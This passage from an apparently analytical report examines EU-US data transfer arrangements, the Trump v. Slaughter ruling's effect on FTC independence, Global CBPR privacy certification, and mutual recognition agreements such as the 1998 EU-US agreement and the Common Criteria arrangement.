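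Safe Harbor lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four, although Privacy Shield improved on it in nearly every respect. Safe Harbor lasted longer mostly because it took longer for anyone to bring it before the Court. A private complaint, rather than the Commission's own monitoring, ended each arrangement, even when the Commission had itself recorded the faults.

### The Data Privacy Framework in court

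The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since 10 July 2023. As under Safe Harbor, companies certify with the Department of Commerce, and the FTC enforces their promises. The new part concerns surveillance. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate and sets up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. The court's decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

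Despite its name, the Review Court is a body within the Department of Justice. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the US government did not send Europeans to the ordinary federal courts because those courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, and someone who suspects secret surveillance usually can't. Under a regulation by the attorney general, the Review Court's judges come from outside the government and serve fixed terms, and the attorney general can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. The government can change the regulation, but under American case law it has to obey it until it does.

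On 3 September 2025 the General Court dismissed Latombe's action to annul the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection des données* (2025), a press release in French, gives the main grounds. The General Court found the Review Court independent because of the rules on appointing and removing its judges, and because neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies may improperly influence its work. Latombe had argued that a judge or independent authority must approve bulk data collection in advance. The General Court read Schrems II as requiring only that a court can review the collection afterwards, which the Review Court can do.

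This endorsement was weaker than it sounds, because the General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. By the time it ruled, President Trump had dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that the attorney general consults before appointing judges to the Review Court. Nash reports that this left the board with too few members to make decisions. The General Court left it to the Commission to monitor such changes. Allioui objects that the Court of Justice has taken later developments into account in past cases.

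Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges.
- An executive act cannot create a tribunal "previously established by law", as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires.
- Bulk collection needs approval in advance.
- The President can secretly extend the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

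As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled on the appeal, and it may never reach these points. In comments published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, Christakis predicts that the court will find the appeal inadmissible, because an individual who challenges an EU decision directly must show that it affects him differently from millions of other users. Schrems did not have to show this, because an Irish court referred the questions in his cases to the Court of Justice. Another contributor to the Forum's comments expects the judges to be eager to consider the merits.

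### Trump v. Slaughter

While that appeal was pending, a US case about the President's power to remove officials weakened a different part of the framework. Under a 1914 statute, the President could remove FTC commissioners only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so the President must be able to control it.

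Schrems's organisation, noyb, called for an end to the framework the same day. Its letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), argues that because the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to supervise data protection, a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. The Commission relied on the FTC for this in the United States, mentioning it more than 250 times in its decision, and noyb says no other American body could take over the role. It adds that the problem will outlast the current administration, since European treaty law now requires something the US Constitution forbids.

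The strength of this argument depends on whether a foreign country must have an independent regulator or whether independence is one factor to weigh. Article 45 requires the Commission only to "take account of" such authorities. noyb replies that the treaties and the Charter rank above the GDPR. The two Schrems rulings don't settle the matter because both concerned government surveillance, not the supervision of companies. But the Commission's position is awkward because, when it approved the framework in 2023, it cited the removal protection that the Supreme Court has now abolished.

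noyb also claims that the ruling destroys the independence of the Data Protection Review Court, and here its case is weaker. Christakis and colleagues, who had recommended a design of this kind in 2022, point out that the Supreme Court objected to Congress limiting the President's power. The Review Court's protection comes from the executive branch limiting itself. The majority also expressly left open whether Congress may protect certain specialised judges, and it kept an older rule that allows protection for lower-ranking officials. This is a convincing reading of the judgment, but it leaves noyb's other objection standing: a President can revoke an executive order. The three authors take no position on whether the FTC is still independent enough.

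The EDPB was more cautious than noyb. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, dated 31 July, its chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the functioning of the framework, but did not ask for repeal. She called an independent authority "one of the key elements" of an adequacy assessment and reminded the Commission of what its decision had said about the FTC.

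The American and European officials in charge of the framework responded to the ruling at a conference in November. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce, who saw no "practical impact" because the FTC still can and must enforce companies' promises. He added that few complaints reach the FTC. A person first complains to the company, then to an independent complaints body, and can go to binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed. She said that an assessment was under way, and that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and does not affect other legal routes for transfers.

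Greenstein's answer deals with whether the FTC still has its powers, but the objection was that a President can now dismiss commissioners who use them against a company he favours, or who refuse to use them as he wishes. An agency's past record cannot show how it will behave under that threat. A better answer is that complaints go through several earlier stages, though most of those stages depend on private bodies, and somebody has to act if a company ignores them.

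The Commission has strong reasons to keep the framework. More than 3,700 organisations were participating in November 2026, up from the figure of about 2,800 Allioui reported a year earlier. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) considers repeal unlikely because the Commission has repeatedly found the United States adequate and sought to encourage international data flows, despite objections from regulators, activists and the Court of Justice. The Commission's conduct in 2013 supports this prediction. The Commission plans its next evaluation for 2027, according to Euronews (2025).

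A court is therefore the more likely threat, as it was before. Latombe's appeal is poorly suited to testing the FTC question because none of his four grounds mentions the agency and an appeal can raise only points of law. Schrems is preparing a new case that would raise the question directly, but he had not filed it by 19 November. noyb says it would prefer an orderly repeal with a transition period. The Court of Justice allowed no such period when it struck down Privacy Shield, and companies that relied on the decision lost their legal basis that day.

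### What a contract can and cannot do

Companies that cannot use an adequacy decision mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written in advance and the sender and recipient sign unchanged. The recipient promises to use the data only for agreed purposes, keep it secure and help people exercise their rights. The people whose data is transferred can enforce most of these promises themselves, although they did not sign the contract. Large corporate groups can instead use binding corporate rules, which are internal rules that a regulator approves.

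Christakis and colleagues report that most transfers from the EU to the United States already take place under the clauses. The clauses do not depend on the FTC. If the recipient breaks its promises, the people affected can sue, and the European regulator that supervises the sender can intervene.

However, a contract binds only the parties to it. If a foreign intelligence agency orders an American company to hand over data, the company cannot use its promise to a German customer to keep the data private as a reason to refuse. The clauses cannot change what the agency is entitled to demand, but they can require the company to check whether the order is lawful, challenge it if there are grounds, disclose as little as possible and tell the customer if the law allows.

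In Schrems II, the Court of Justice upheld standard contractual clauses, but only because they place duties on the exporter, the company that sends the data. Before a transfer, the exporter must check whether the destination country's law and practice would let the recipient comply with the clauses. If they would not, the exporter must add safeguards that solve the problem. If no safeguard can, it must suspend the transfer, and if it does not, its regulator must stop the transfer.

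These duties are hard to meet. Encryption can help when the key stays in Europe and the recipient only stores the data, but it doesn't solve the problem for a payroll service, which has to read the salaries it processes. The exporter also has to judge foreign surveillance law, which took the Commission and the Court years in the American case. To use the servers in Singapore, the German manufacturer would have to study Singaporean law on government access, and so would every other European company that sends data there, unless the Commission had assessed that law for all of them in an adequacy decision.

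After Schrems II, Facebook's owner, Meta, continued to send European users' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, with extra safeguards of its own. In May 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission found that these did not make up for the shortcomings of American law, and fined Meta €1.2 billion. The Irish regulator had proposed only to order a halt to the transfers, but other European regulators objected and the EDPB required it to impose a fine as well. Meta had about five months to stop the transfers, but the European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in July, before the deadline, which allowed Meta to continue them.

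Whether the clauses are a good fallback therefore depends on why an adequacy decision fails. If the Court of Justice struck down the current framework because the FTC is no longer independent, companies could switch to the clauses and still rely on Executive Order 14086, whose limits on surveillance protect European data however it reaches the United States. If the Court instead found that the order or the Review Court gives too little protection against surveillance, companies using the clauses would face the same defects in American law, as Meta did.

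## How does cross-border privacy certification work, and why is it still small?

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (Global CBPR) system certifies individual companies, whereas adequacy decisions apply to countries and standard contractual clauses bind the companies that sign them. Companies join voluntarily by asking an approved body to check how they handle personal data, and those that pass can show the certificate to customers and regulators in other countries. Only about 100 companies held certificates when the system launched in June 2025, probably in large part because few countries give the certificate any legal effect.

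### How a company gets certified

Suppose the American provider of the purchasing agent wants a certificate for its own database of customers and sales contacts, some of whom live in Singapore. It first fills in a questionnaire comparing its practices with the 50 programme requirements that a certified company must meet. For example, it must tell people why it collects their data, collect only what is relevant to that purpose, and let them see and correct their records. The Global CBPR Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) allows assessors to require more than this, but not less.

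The provider then sends its answers to an accountability agent, which is an approved certification body, not an AI agent. Under the Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Recognition Application*, the body must verify the answers, but it can choose whether to interview staff, inspect the data systems or scan the website. It tells the provider what to change, checks the changes and issues the certificate. A public directory shows what the certificate covers, when it expires and who handles complaints.

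The provider must declare every year that it still complies. The accountability agent must also carry out "regular comprehensive reviews", though the rules don't specify how often. The accountability agent must review the provider immediately if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or if the provider's privacy policy changes materially. Replacing the AI model inside the purchasing agent would not in itself trigger a review.

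If a sales contact in Singapore thinks the provider has misused her details, she complains to the provider first and then to the accountability agent. The accountability agent can set a deadline for fixing the problem, suspend the provider's right to display the seal, publicise the breach or impose a fine. If the provider misses the deadline, it can lose its certificate. If the unresolved breach may also be illegal, the accountability agent must refer it to a public authority, which for this provider is the FTC. As under Safe Harbor, the FTC can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice.

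Accountability agents can charge the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. To limit this, an agent must separate its certification staff from its sales and consulting staff, and it may not sell an applicant advice on privacy practices or certify a company that has undue influence over it. However, the Global CBPR Forum's *Global CBPR Program Requirements* also expects the agent to help applicants change their policies where appropriate, so it still gives some advice to the companies it assesses.

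### A separate certificate for processors

The CBPR certificate is for controllers, the companies that decide why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The American provider is a controller for its own sales contacts, but when a factory in Singapore uses the purchasing agent, the provider is normally a processor for the names of the factory's buyers.

Processors can apply for a different certificate, Privacy Recognition for Processors (PRP). The steps are much the same, but there are only 18 requirements, eight on security and ten on accountability. They include having a security policy, telling the controller about security incidents, and deleting or returning data when the work is finished.

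Public enforcement is weaker for processors. The Forum acknowledges in its rules that the privacy authority in some member countries may be unable to act directly against a certified processor, and may have to act against the controller or leave enforcement to the accountability agent under the agent's contract with the processor. The controller also remains responsible for what the processor does. If the factory holds a CBPR certificate itself, it must check and supervise the provider even if the provider has a PRP certificate. The PRP certificate can help the factory choose a provider, but it does not remove any of the factory's duties.

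### From APEC to the Global CBPR Forum

The system started running in APEC in about mid-2013. In April 2022 the participating economies founded the Global CBPR Forum, which can admit members from outside the Asia-Pacific. The US Department of Commerce's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Declaration FAQ* (2022) said that companies with APEC certificates would transfer automatically on the same terms. Many of the roughly 100 companies at the 2025 launch therefore probably already held APEC certificates.

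TrustArc, a privacy certification company, lists ten members of the Forum: Australia, Canada, Chinese Taipei, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own data protection law. To join, a government must show that its legal system is in line with the Forum's framework and say it intends to use at least one accountability agent. Its privacy authority must also take part in the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement. Britain, Bermuda, Mauritius and Nigeria are associates, a status for governments not ready to run the system.

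The enforcement arrangement lets privacy authorities share information, refer cases to each other and investigate together. If Singapore's regulator needed evidence held by the American provider, it could ask the FTC for help. The FTC could refuse, because all help under the arrangement is discretionary. Authorities from outside the Forum can take part too, and those of Thailand and South Africa have recently joined.

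The Forum is also raising its standard from 50 requirements to 57 on 1 April 2027 and changing three of the existing ones. The Global CBPR Forum's *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability* lists new duties to assess risks, tell people when a breach has exposed their data, and take more care with sensitive data and children's data. Companies that are already certified must meet the new standard when they next recertify.

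### The dispute over TRUSTe

The first accountability agent was TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals for websites. Privacy groups objected as soon as APEC approved it in 2013. In *The APEC Cross Border Privacy Rules system*, a statement to APEC officials, Waters (2013) complained that the officials had accepted TRUSTe's promises about its future conduct on trust. He warned that the approval set a low standard for later applicants.

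In December 2014, six organisations asked APEC to reform the system or close it, and not to renew TRUSTe's approval. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Urgent call for reform or closure* (2014) sets out their case. APEC's criteria tied security measures to the sensitivity of the data and the likely harm, but TRUSTe's tied them to the size of the business. TRUSTe had certified two companies, Yodlee and Lynda.com, that shared major owners with it, and one person was a director of both TRUSTe and Lynda.com. The privacy policy on some of Yodlee's websites excluded from TRUSTe's programme everything behind the login, where most of the personal data was likely to be.

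A few weeks earlier, TRUSTe had agreed to pay $200,000 to settle an FTC case. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 annual reviews it had promised. It also alleged that TRUSTe had kept certifying companies whose websites described TRUSTe as a non-profit, although it had been a for-profit company since 2008.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, concerns TRUSTe's seals for websites, children's privacy, Safe Harbor, cloud services, apps, data collection and smart grids, but not its APEC certificates. The missed reviews ended before the APEC system was running. Even so, the case reflects badly on APEC's choice of TRUSTe, because the company had been neglecting annual reviews until a few months before APEC gave it a job that depended on them. According to the six organisations, TRUSTe did not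 disclose the problem in its application. The FTC's final order is broader than the complaint and covers any seal TRUSTe offers for a company's website, so it could also apply to an APEC seal.

In *Privacy Self-Regulation in Crisis?*, Connolly, Greenleaf and Waters (2014) argued that TRUSTe should lose its status as an accountability agent. Connolly and Waters had campaigned against TRUSTe, so the article is partly advocacy, but the FTC's findings support its central complaint, which was about annual reviews. TRUSTe kept its status, and its parent company, TrustArc (2026), still sells CBPR certification under the TRUSTe name.

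The six organisations also complained that more companies were falsely claiming APEC certification than had it. The FTC later acted against a few of them. The first case, against a vaporiser company called Vipvape, ended in a final order in 2016, according to *FTC Order in APEC Cross Border Case Approved*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn. In February 2017, the FTC announced settlements with Sentinel Labs, SpyChatter and Vir2us, which had all claimed in their privacy policies to take part in the APEC system but had never been certified (FTC, 2017). The settlements banned further false claims, and each violation of a final order could bring a penalty of up to $40,654.

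WilmerHale (2017), another law firm, cites these cases, along with 39 similar ones over Safe Harbor, as evidence that voluntary schemes are "not toothless". That is true for companies that falsely claim to have a certificate, because an investigator can check the claim against a list. Checking whether a certified company follows the requirements is much harder, and none of the four APEC cases tested that.

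The system's defenders reply that regulators could never check every company themselves. Baker (2026) argues in *Global CBPRs* that accountability agents can do the routine checks to a common standard, leaving regulators free to pursue the worst offenders. She adds that small companies suffer most when every country has its own procedure. Baker is responsible for data protection at the DIFC, which belongs to the Forum.

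Some of the rules now address complaints from the six organisations, which had said that there was no reliable list of certified companies and that nobody published expiry dates. The Forum's directory must now include expiry dates and contact details. But a company can still leave some of its data outside the certificate. The Forum encourages companies to treat all personal data the same way but doesn't require it. A customer would have to look up the certificate's scope in the directory to learn which data it excludes.

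### Why so few companies have joined

The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) counts about 100 certified companies at the launch, covering more than 2,000 entities such as subsidiaries. The number of companies grew by 30% in the first nine months, which would bring it to about 130. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework has more than 3,700. The average of 20 entities per CBPR company suggests that many of these companies are large corporate groups, although a few very large ones could account for most of the entities.

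Cost is one possible reason. A company has to prepare the paperwork, pay for the review and fix whatever the accountability agent finds, and the Forum's rules do not limit the fees. Supporters say certification saves money overall. ABAC Philippines (2020), a business group, argued that a common baseline reduces the need to work through each country's privacy rules and especially helps small firms. The saving is doubtful because national law still applies wherever it is stricter than the programme requirements or different from them, so a certified company still has to find out what that law says.

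The comparison with the EU-US framework doesn't show how much cost matters. Self-certification under that framework is probably cheaper than an outside review, but it also brings a bigger benefit, since certified companies can freely receive European data.

The lack of legal benefit is a more convincing explanation. The Forum's annual report names only four jurisdictions that recognise the CBPR certificate as a legal mechanism for transfers: Japan, Singapore, the DIFC and Bermuda. Of these, it names only Singapore as also recognising the PRP certificate. A PRP certificate could therefore give a Singaporean factory a legal basis for sending its buyers' names to the American provider. For a customer in Mexico or the Philippines, the same certificate may only be evidence of good practice. CIPL, a think tank that supports the system, notes in its *Global CBPR and PRP Systems Playbook* (2026)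 that companies can go on using contracts and other transfer tools instead. A company whose contracts already cover its transfers has little reason to pay for a certificate as well.

The standard has also required less than many national laws. Until April 2027, a company can be certified without meeting any specific requirement to tell people about a data breach. CIPL, which supports the system, says the 2026 additions cover topics that are common in national privacy laws but were missing from the system.

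A low standard should attract companies because it is easier to meet. If it discourages them, that is probably because governments with stricter laws are reluctant to recognise the certificate, which leaves companies little reason to get one. The new requirements will partly test this explanation. If the low standard was what held governments back, more of them should recognise the certificate after April 2027. Otherwise, companies will have to meet stricter requirements for a certificate that is no more useful to them.

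### European data in Japan

Japan recognises the CBPR certificate in general, but not as a basis for sending European data on to another country. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) attributes this exclusion to the fourth of Japan's Supplementary Rules, and notes that recital 79 of the adequacy decision explains it.

According to the decision's text, in a copy published by ProteusCyber, a Japanese company can instead ask for the person's consent. Without consent, it can generally send the data only to a country whose protection Japan's regulator has found equivalent, or to a recipient with which it has a contract or other binding arrangement that ensures protection equivalent to Japanese law and the Supplementary Rules combined.

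A certificate meets neither condition, because it does not assess the protection in the recipient's country or create a binding arrangement between the recipient and the Japanese company that sends the data. If the Japanese supplier from the earlier example shared customer details with a certified marketing company in the United States, the supplier could rely on the certificate for its Japanese customers' details. It would need a contract or consent to share the names of the German manufacturer's buyers.

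The Commission found in 2023 that the Japanese regulator's guidance did not mention this exclusion, and asked the regulator to add it. The regulator had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations of its own, so there was little evidence of whether companies were following them. The exclusion names only the APEC system, but the global system has the same requirements until April 2027, so the same objections would apply to it.

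### What "72% aligned" means

In March 2026, *Mapping Updated Global CBPR and Global PRP Systems' Program Requirements*, by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), found that 72% of the updated CBPR requirements align with the GDPR. This gave supporters apparent evidence that the system was already close to European law. CIPL is part of a law firm and receives funding from that firm and more than 85 member companies. It wants the EU to take part in the Forum, starting as an associate.

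CIPL asked whether a European regulator could use the GDPR to enforce each CBPR requirement. It marked a requirement "aligned" if a GDPR provision supported it directly and "similar" if the support was only implicit. It marked 72% of the CBPR requirements as aligned and 28% as similar, and found none without support. Of the PRP requirements, 76% were aligned.

The percentage measures how much of CBPR a European regulator could enforce, not how much of the GDPR a certified company meets. A scheme whose only requirement was to publish a privacy notice would score 100% by this method. Supporters have already blurred the difference. Sridhar (2026), in *Why the Global Cross Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) and Privacy Recognition*, reports that "the CBPR and GDPR are 72% aligned", as though the figure also measured how much of the GDPR is covered by CBPR.

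The method also takes little account of how strict the rules are. One new CBPR requirement lets people withdraw consent once the company no longer needs their data for the original purpose, while the GDPR lets them withdraw it at any time. CIPL still counts the requirement as aligned, because a regulator that can enforce the stronger right can also enforce the weaker one. CIPL also marks CBPR down for being stricter. CBPR requires companies to have a procedure for handling privacy complaints, which the GDPR does not expressly require, so CIPL rates most of the requirements in that area as only similar.

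CIPL also made the comparison in reverse and found five topics in the GDPR that CBPR doesn't cover:

- "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using data without consent
- the right to take one's data to another service
- automated decisions
- building data protection into products from the start
- onward transfers to other countries

CIPL presents these gaps as a starting point for talks with the EU, which is reasonable, but they do not affect the 72%.

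CIPL made a further comparison using 82 factors from the EDPB's guidance on certification. It found that more than 80% were aligned or similar and 6% were different. It set others aside as not relevant, including an independent assessment of the law in the recipient's country. European courts treat that assessment as central, as the ruling that struck down Privacy Shield showed. CBPR does require companies to have procedures for responding to government orders, but those procedures have the same limits as contract clauses.

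### Does processor certification suit AI agents?

Sridhar argues that PRP certification is increasingly relevant to cloud companies that use AI agents. Agents can run continuously, use many connected tools and move data between countries, so customers want proof that the company behind them has its data under control. She is a vice president at BBB National Programs, an accountability agent that certifies the kind of company she is addressing.

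The certificate would be of some use for the purchasing agent, which collects personal details from every supplier it contacts. An outside body would have checked that the American provider protects the names it handles, follows its customer's instructions and reports security incidents to the customer.

But the requirements were written for ordinary data processing. They grew out of the 2015 rules of APEC's Privacy Recognition for Processors System (APEC 2015), and the 2026 update left them unchanged. They are about protecting personal data, and the agent could order 10,000 unwanted ball bearings without mishandling anyone's data. So a certificate would not show that the agent stays below its spending cap, waits for the purchasing manager's approval or stops when told to.

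Sridhar recommends PRP as one part of a company's AI governance, which is easier to defend than the claim that it suits agents in general. Baker goes further and proposes adding AI sections to the CBPR system. These would cover the origin of training data, transparency, security and ways to challenge automated decisions, but she does not list limits on what an agent may do.

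## What do mutual recognition agreements accept, and when do they work?

Under most mutual recognition agreements, each country keeps its own rules and agrees only to trust the other's laboratories to test against them. Agreements to accept the other country's rules are rare. Even the more limited kind often fails. The best-documented case, a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, covered six sectors, but only two were working under its original terms in 2016.

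### Accepting a test or accepting a rule

Suppose Japan required every purchasing agent to wait for a person's approval before making a large payment. If Japan accepted American tests but not American rules, an American provider would still have to build the approval step. If Japan accepted American rules, an agent without that step could make large payments in Japan as long as the agent was legal in the United States.

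Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found that only the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand are full examples of countries accepting each other's rules for goods. Both also harmonise some rules, and the EU has the Commission to police its members and a court that can overrule them.

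Agreements to accept tests are much more common. The same paper counted more than 130, mostly for telecoms equipment, medicine manufacturing and electronics. Companies must still build to different requirements under these agreements, which accounts for most of the cost of differing rules. Economists have found that the agreements increase trade, though the evidence is fairly weak because few governments report how often companies use them.

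### Who checks the laboratories

Trade lawyers use the term conformity assessment for testing, inspection and certification that show a product meets set requirements. Before Japan accepts an American laboratory's report, it needs some reason to think the laboratory is competent, which accreditation is meant to provide. An accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, usually against an international standard, and rechecks them periodically, but it doesn't test the products.

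Accreditation bodies have also formed international networks in which they recognise each other's work. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that these networks place no obligations on governments, so a regulator can still reject a report from an accredited laboratory. An agreement between governments adds an obligation to accept such reports. Typically, an authority in the exporting country nominates laboratories, the importing country confirms or opposes them, and it must then accept reports from those it confirmed.

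Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a particular test properly, but it cannot make up for a poor test. If nobody has agreed how to test whether an agent's approval step works, an accreditation body has little basis for assessing the laboratory.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

Business leaders on both sides of the Atlantic had pressed for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) delivered at most the "one test". Under Article 4, it does not require either side to accept the other's technical rules.

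Under Article 15, regulators also keep the power to recall or ban a product they find unsafe, but they must explain the decision to the other side within 15 days. Each side must normally give 60 days' notice of changes to its rules. If one side challenges a laboratory and the joint committee can't settle the matter within ten days, the challenger can have the laboratory suspended.

Six annexes applied these terms to particular sectors:

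| Annex | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation from December 2000 | International standards and a global market |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (electrical interference between devices) | In operation from December 2000 | Similar to telecoms |
| Recreational craft | In operation from 2000 to 2006 | The EU added rules that the annex did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation; the EU suspended it in 2003 | The US regulator would not rely on European checks of laboratories |
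| Medical devices | Defunct in 2003, after an extended trial period | Different views of risk, and unfinished joint work |
| Medicine factories | Never in operation in its 1998 form | The US regulator wanted to examine each EU country's system |

The telecoms annex worked partly because it had become less necessary. In 1998 the EU relaxed its rules to let manufacturers declare their own telecoms equipment compliant, which reduced the need for approved laboratories. Even so, by June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories and certifiers for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

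The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because the two systems were different. European manufacturers could declare their own products safe, and authorities checked them once they were on sale. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required an approved laboratory to certify electrical equipment for workplaces. American exporters therefore already had easy access to Europe, while European exporters needed the agreement to get similar access to the United States.

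The annex required OSHA to "rely on" European authorities for on-site reviews of European laboratories. OSHA insisted on doing its own reviews and began charging for them in October 2000. It also rejected some applications because they were incomplete or not in English. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a functioning joint committee could have solved the problems with the applications.

They also write, mistakenly, that neither side suspended the annex. The Council of the European Union suspended the EU's obligations in full in its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* (2003), on the ground that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising laboratories. The EU later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations instead. OSHA refused in December 2010, and its head called the existing system "reliable and cost-effective", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA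 decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*.

This dispute could have stopped the telecoms annex too, because the negotiators had agreed that the telecoms and electromagnetic annexes would start only if OSHA accepted a representative number of European laboratories for electrical safety. The US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that the joint committee amended the transitional terms of both annexes, probably to get round this condition.

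A change in the rules can end recognition that is already working, as happened with the boat annex. It covered safety, and no longer matched European law after the EU added requirements on noise and emissions. Few people were using it anyway. American boat builders preferred the European certifiers they already worked with, and only one American body had applied to certify boats under the annex.

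*Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) estimates that the agreement succeeded for only about a fifth of export flows. Most of the problems arose in three sectors that the EU had brought into the talks to balance the deal. A balanced package made sense to trade negotiators, but regulators had to make it work, and they had little reason to trust a foreign laboratory in exchange for better access to someone else's market. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito conclude that domestic regulators must be satisfied, during the talks and afterwards, that nobody is weakening their safety goals.

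The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic coalition of consumer groups, argued that the agreements loosen oversight, hand public duties to private bodies abroad, and can freeze standards by tying two systems together. The 1998 agreement gives little support to the last point, since the EU did raise its standards for boats, and the annex stopped working as a result. The complaint about private bodies is stronger, because a laboratory that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient, as privacy certifiers do, and a foreign regulator is less able to monitor it.

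### Medicine factories

The EU and the United States took about 20 years to make recognition work for medicine factories. The 1998 annex gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. The FDA reviewed EU law and each member state's law and practice, and wanted joint training and inspections before it accepted any country. It said it did not have the money for all this work, and the two sides never finished it.

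The EU and the US began a second attempt at mutual recognition in 2014, using a different method. European inspectorates already audited one another under a Joint Audit Programme, and the FDA sent observers to those audits. *TTIP as a Platform for Progress in Pharma and Medtech Regulations* (2016) quotes a document on the negotiations that calls it "remarkable" that the FDA would essentially rely on an internal EU system. Under the plan, the FDA would decide on each country within three months of receiving that country's audit report.

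The new agreement took effect in November 2017, by which time the FDA had accepted the inspectorates of eight EU countries. The FDA accepted the last of the 28 in July 2019, five years after the work began. The EU had only one American agency to assess and finished in 2017.

The new agreement was easier to put into practice because both sides could start with the countries that were ready. It is also narrow. The FDA can use a French inspector's report on a factory in France instead of sending its own staff, but it can still inspect the factory, and it still decides whether to approve the medicine. The agreement initially excluded vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

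### When the rules already match

Mutual recognition was much easier for ship equipment. The *Agreement between the European Community and the United States of America* (2004) allows equipment such as life jackets to be sold in the United States without further testing if an approved body has certified it under EU rules, and the same applies in the other direction. Its article on the equivalence of technical regulations goes further than the 1998 text.

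Both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation, the UN's shipping agency, for the 49 types of equipment covered, so neither had to accept much that differed from its own rules. The negotiations were short because others had already spent years agreeing on the standards. The EU's other agreements had mixed results. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that those with Australia and New Zealand worked well for a modest amount of trade, while the one with Canada ran into trouble over medical devices because Canada wanted control over laboratories in the EU.

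### Security certificates that lose value abroad

Digital security has had a recognition scheme since the late 1990s, based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer sets out what its product is supposed to protect against, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues a certificate. The standard has seven assurance levels. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, but the product is not necessarily more secure.

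About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. They used to accept one another's certificates up to level 4, but since a revision in 2014 the general limit has been level 2. If a German laboratory evaluates a firewall at level 4, other members need only treat the result as level 2. For some kinds of product, experts from several countries have written common security requirements, and members also accept certificates based on those.

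The members wanted results that laboratories in different countries could reproduce. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so two competent laboratories are more likely to disagree. A smaller group of European countries agreed to accept one another's evaluations at higher levels, including the highest levels for products such as smart cards.

The arrangement does not cover the most demanding evaluations, which matter most for sensitive uses. A certificate applies only to the version and configuration of the product that the laboratory tested. All members accept certificates but only some issue them, so recognition is partly one-way even in this multilateral scheme.

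### Are adequacy decisions a form of mutual recognition?

The EU's adequacy decisions on data protection look closer to accepting foreign rules than to accepting foreign tests. A Japanese company that receives European data mostly follows Japanese law, with the Supplementary Rules added. But trade lawyers disagree about whether the decisions count as recognition under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty.

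GATS normally requires a country to treat services from all WTO members alike. Article VII lets a country recognise the standards of some members and not others, but it must give the rest an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable agreement. It must also notify the WTO of its recognition agreements.

GATS Article VII covers standards or criteria for the "authorization, licensing or certification" of companies that supply services. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, argues that all 15 EU adequacy decisions in force when she wrote fell under this article. On her reading, the factors the Commission examines are the criteria, and an adequacy decision authorises every company it covers to receive European data. Another scholar, Mishra, had applied the article only to the American decision, because only American companies have to certify.

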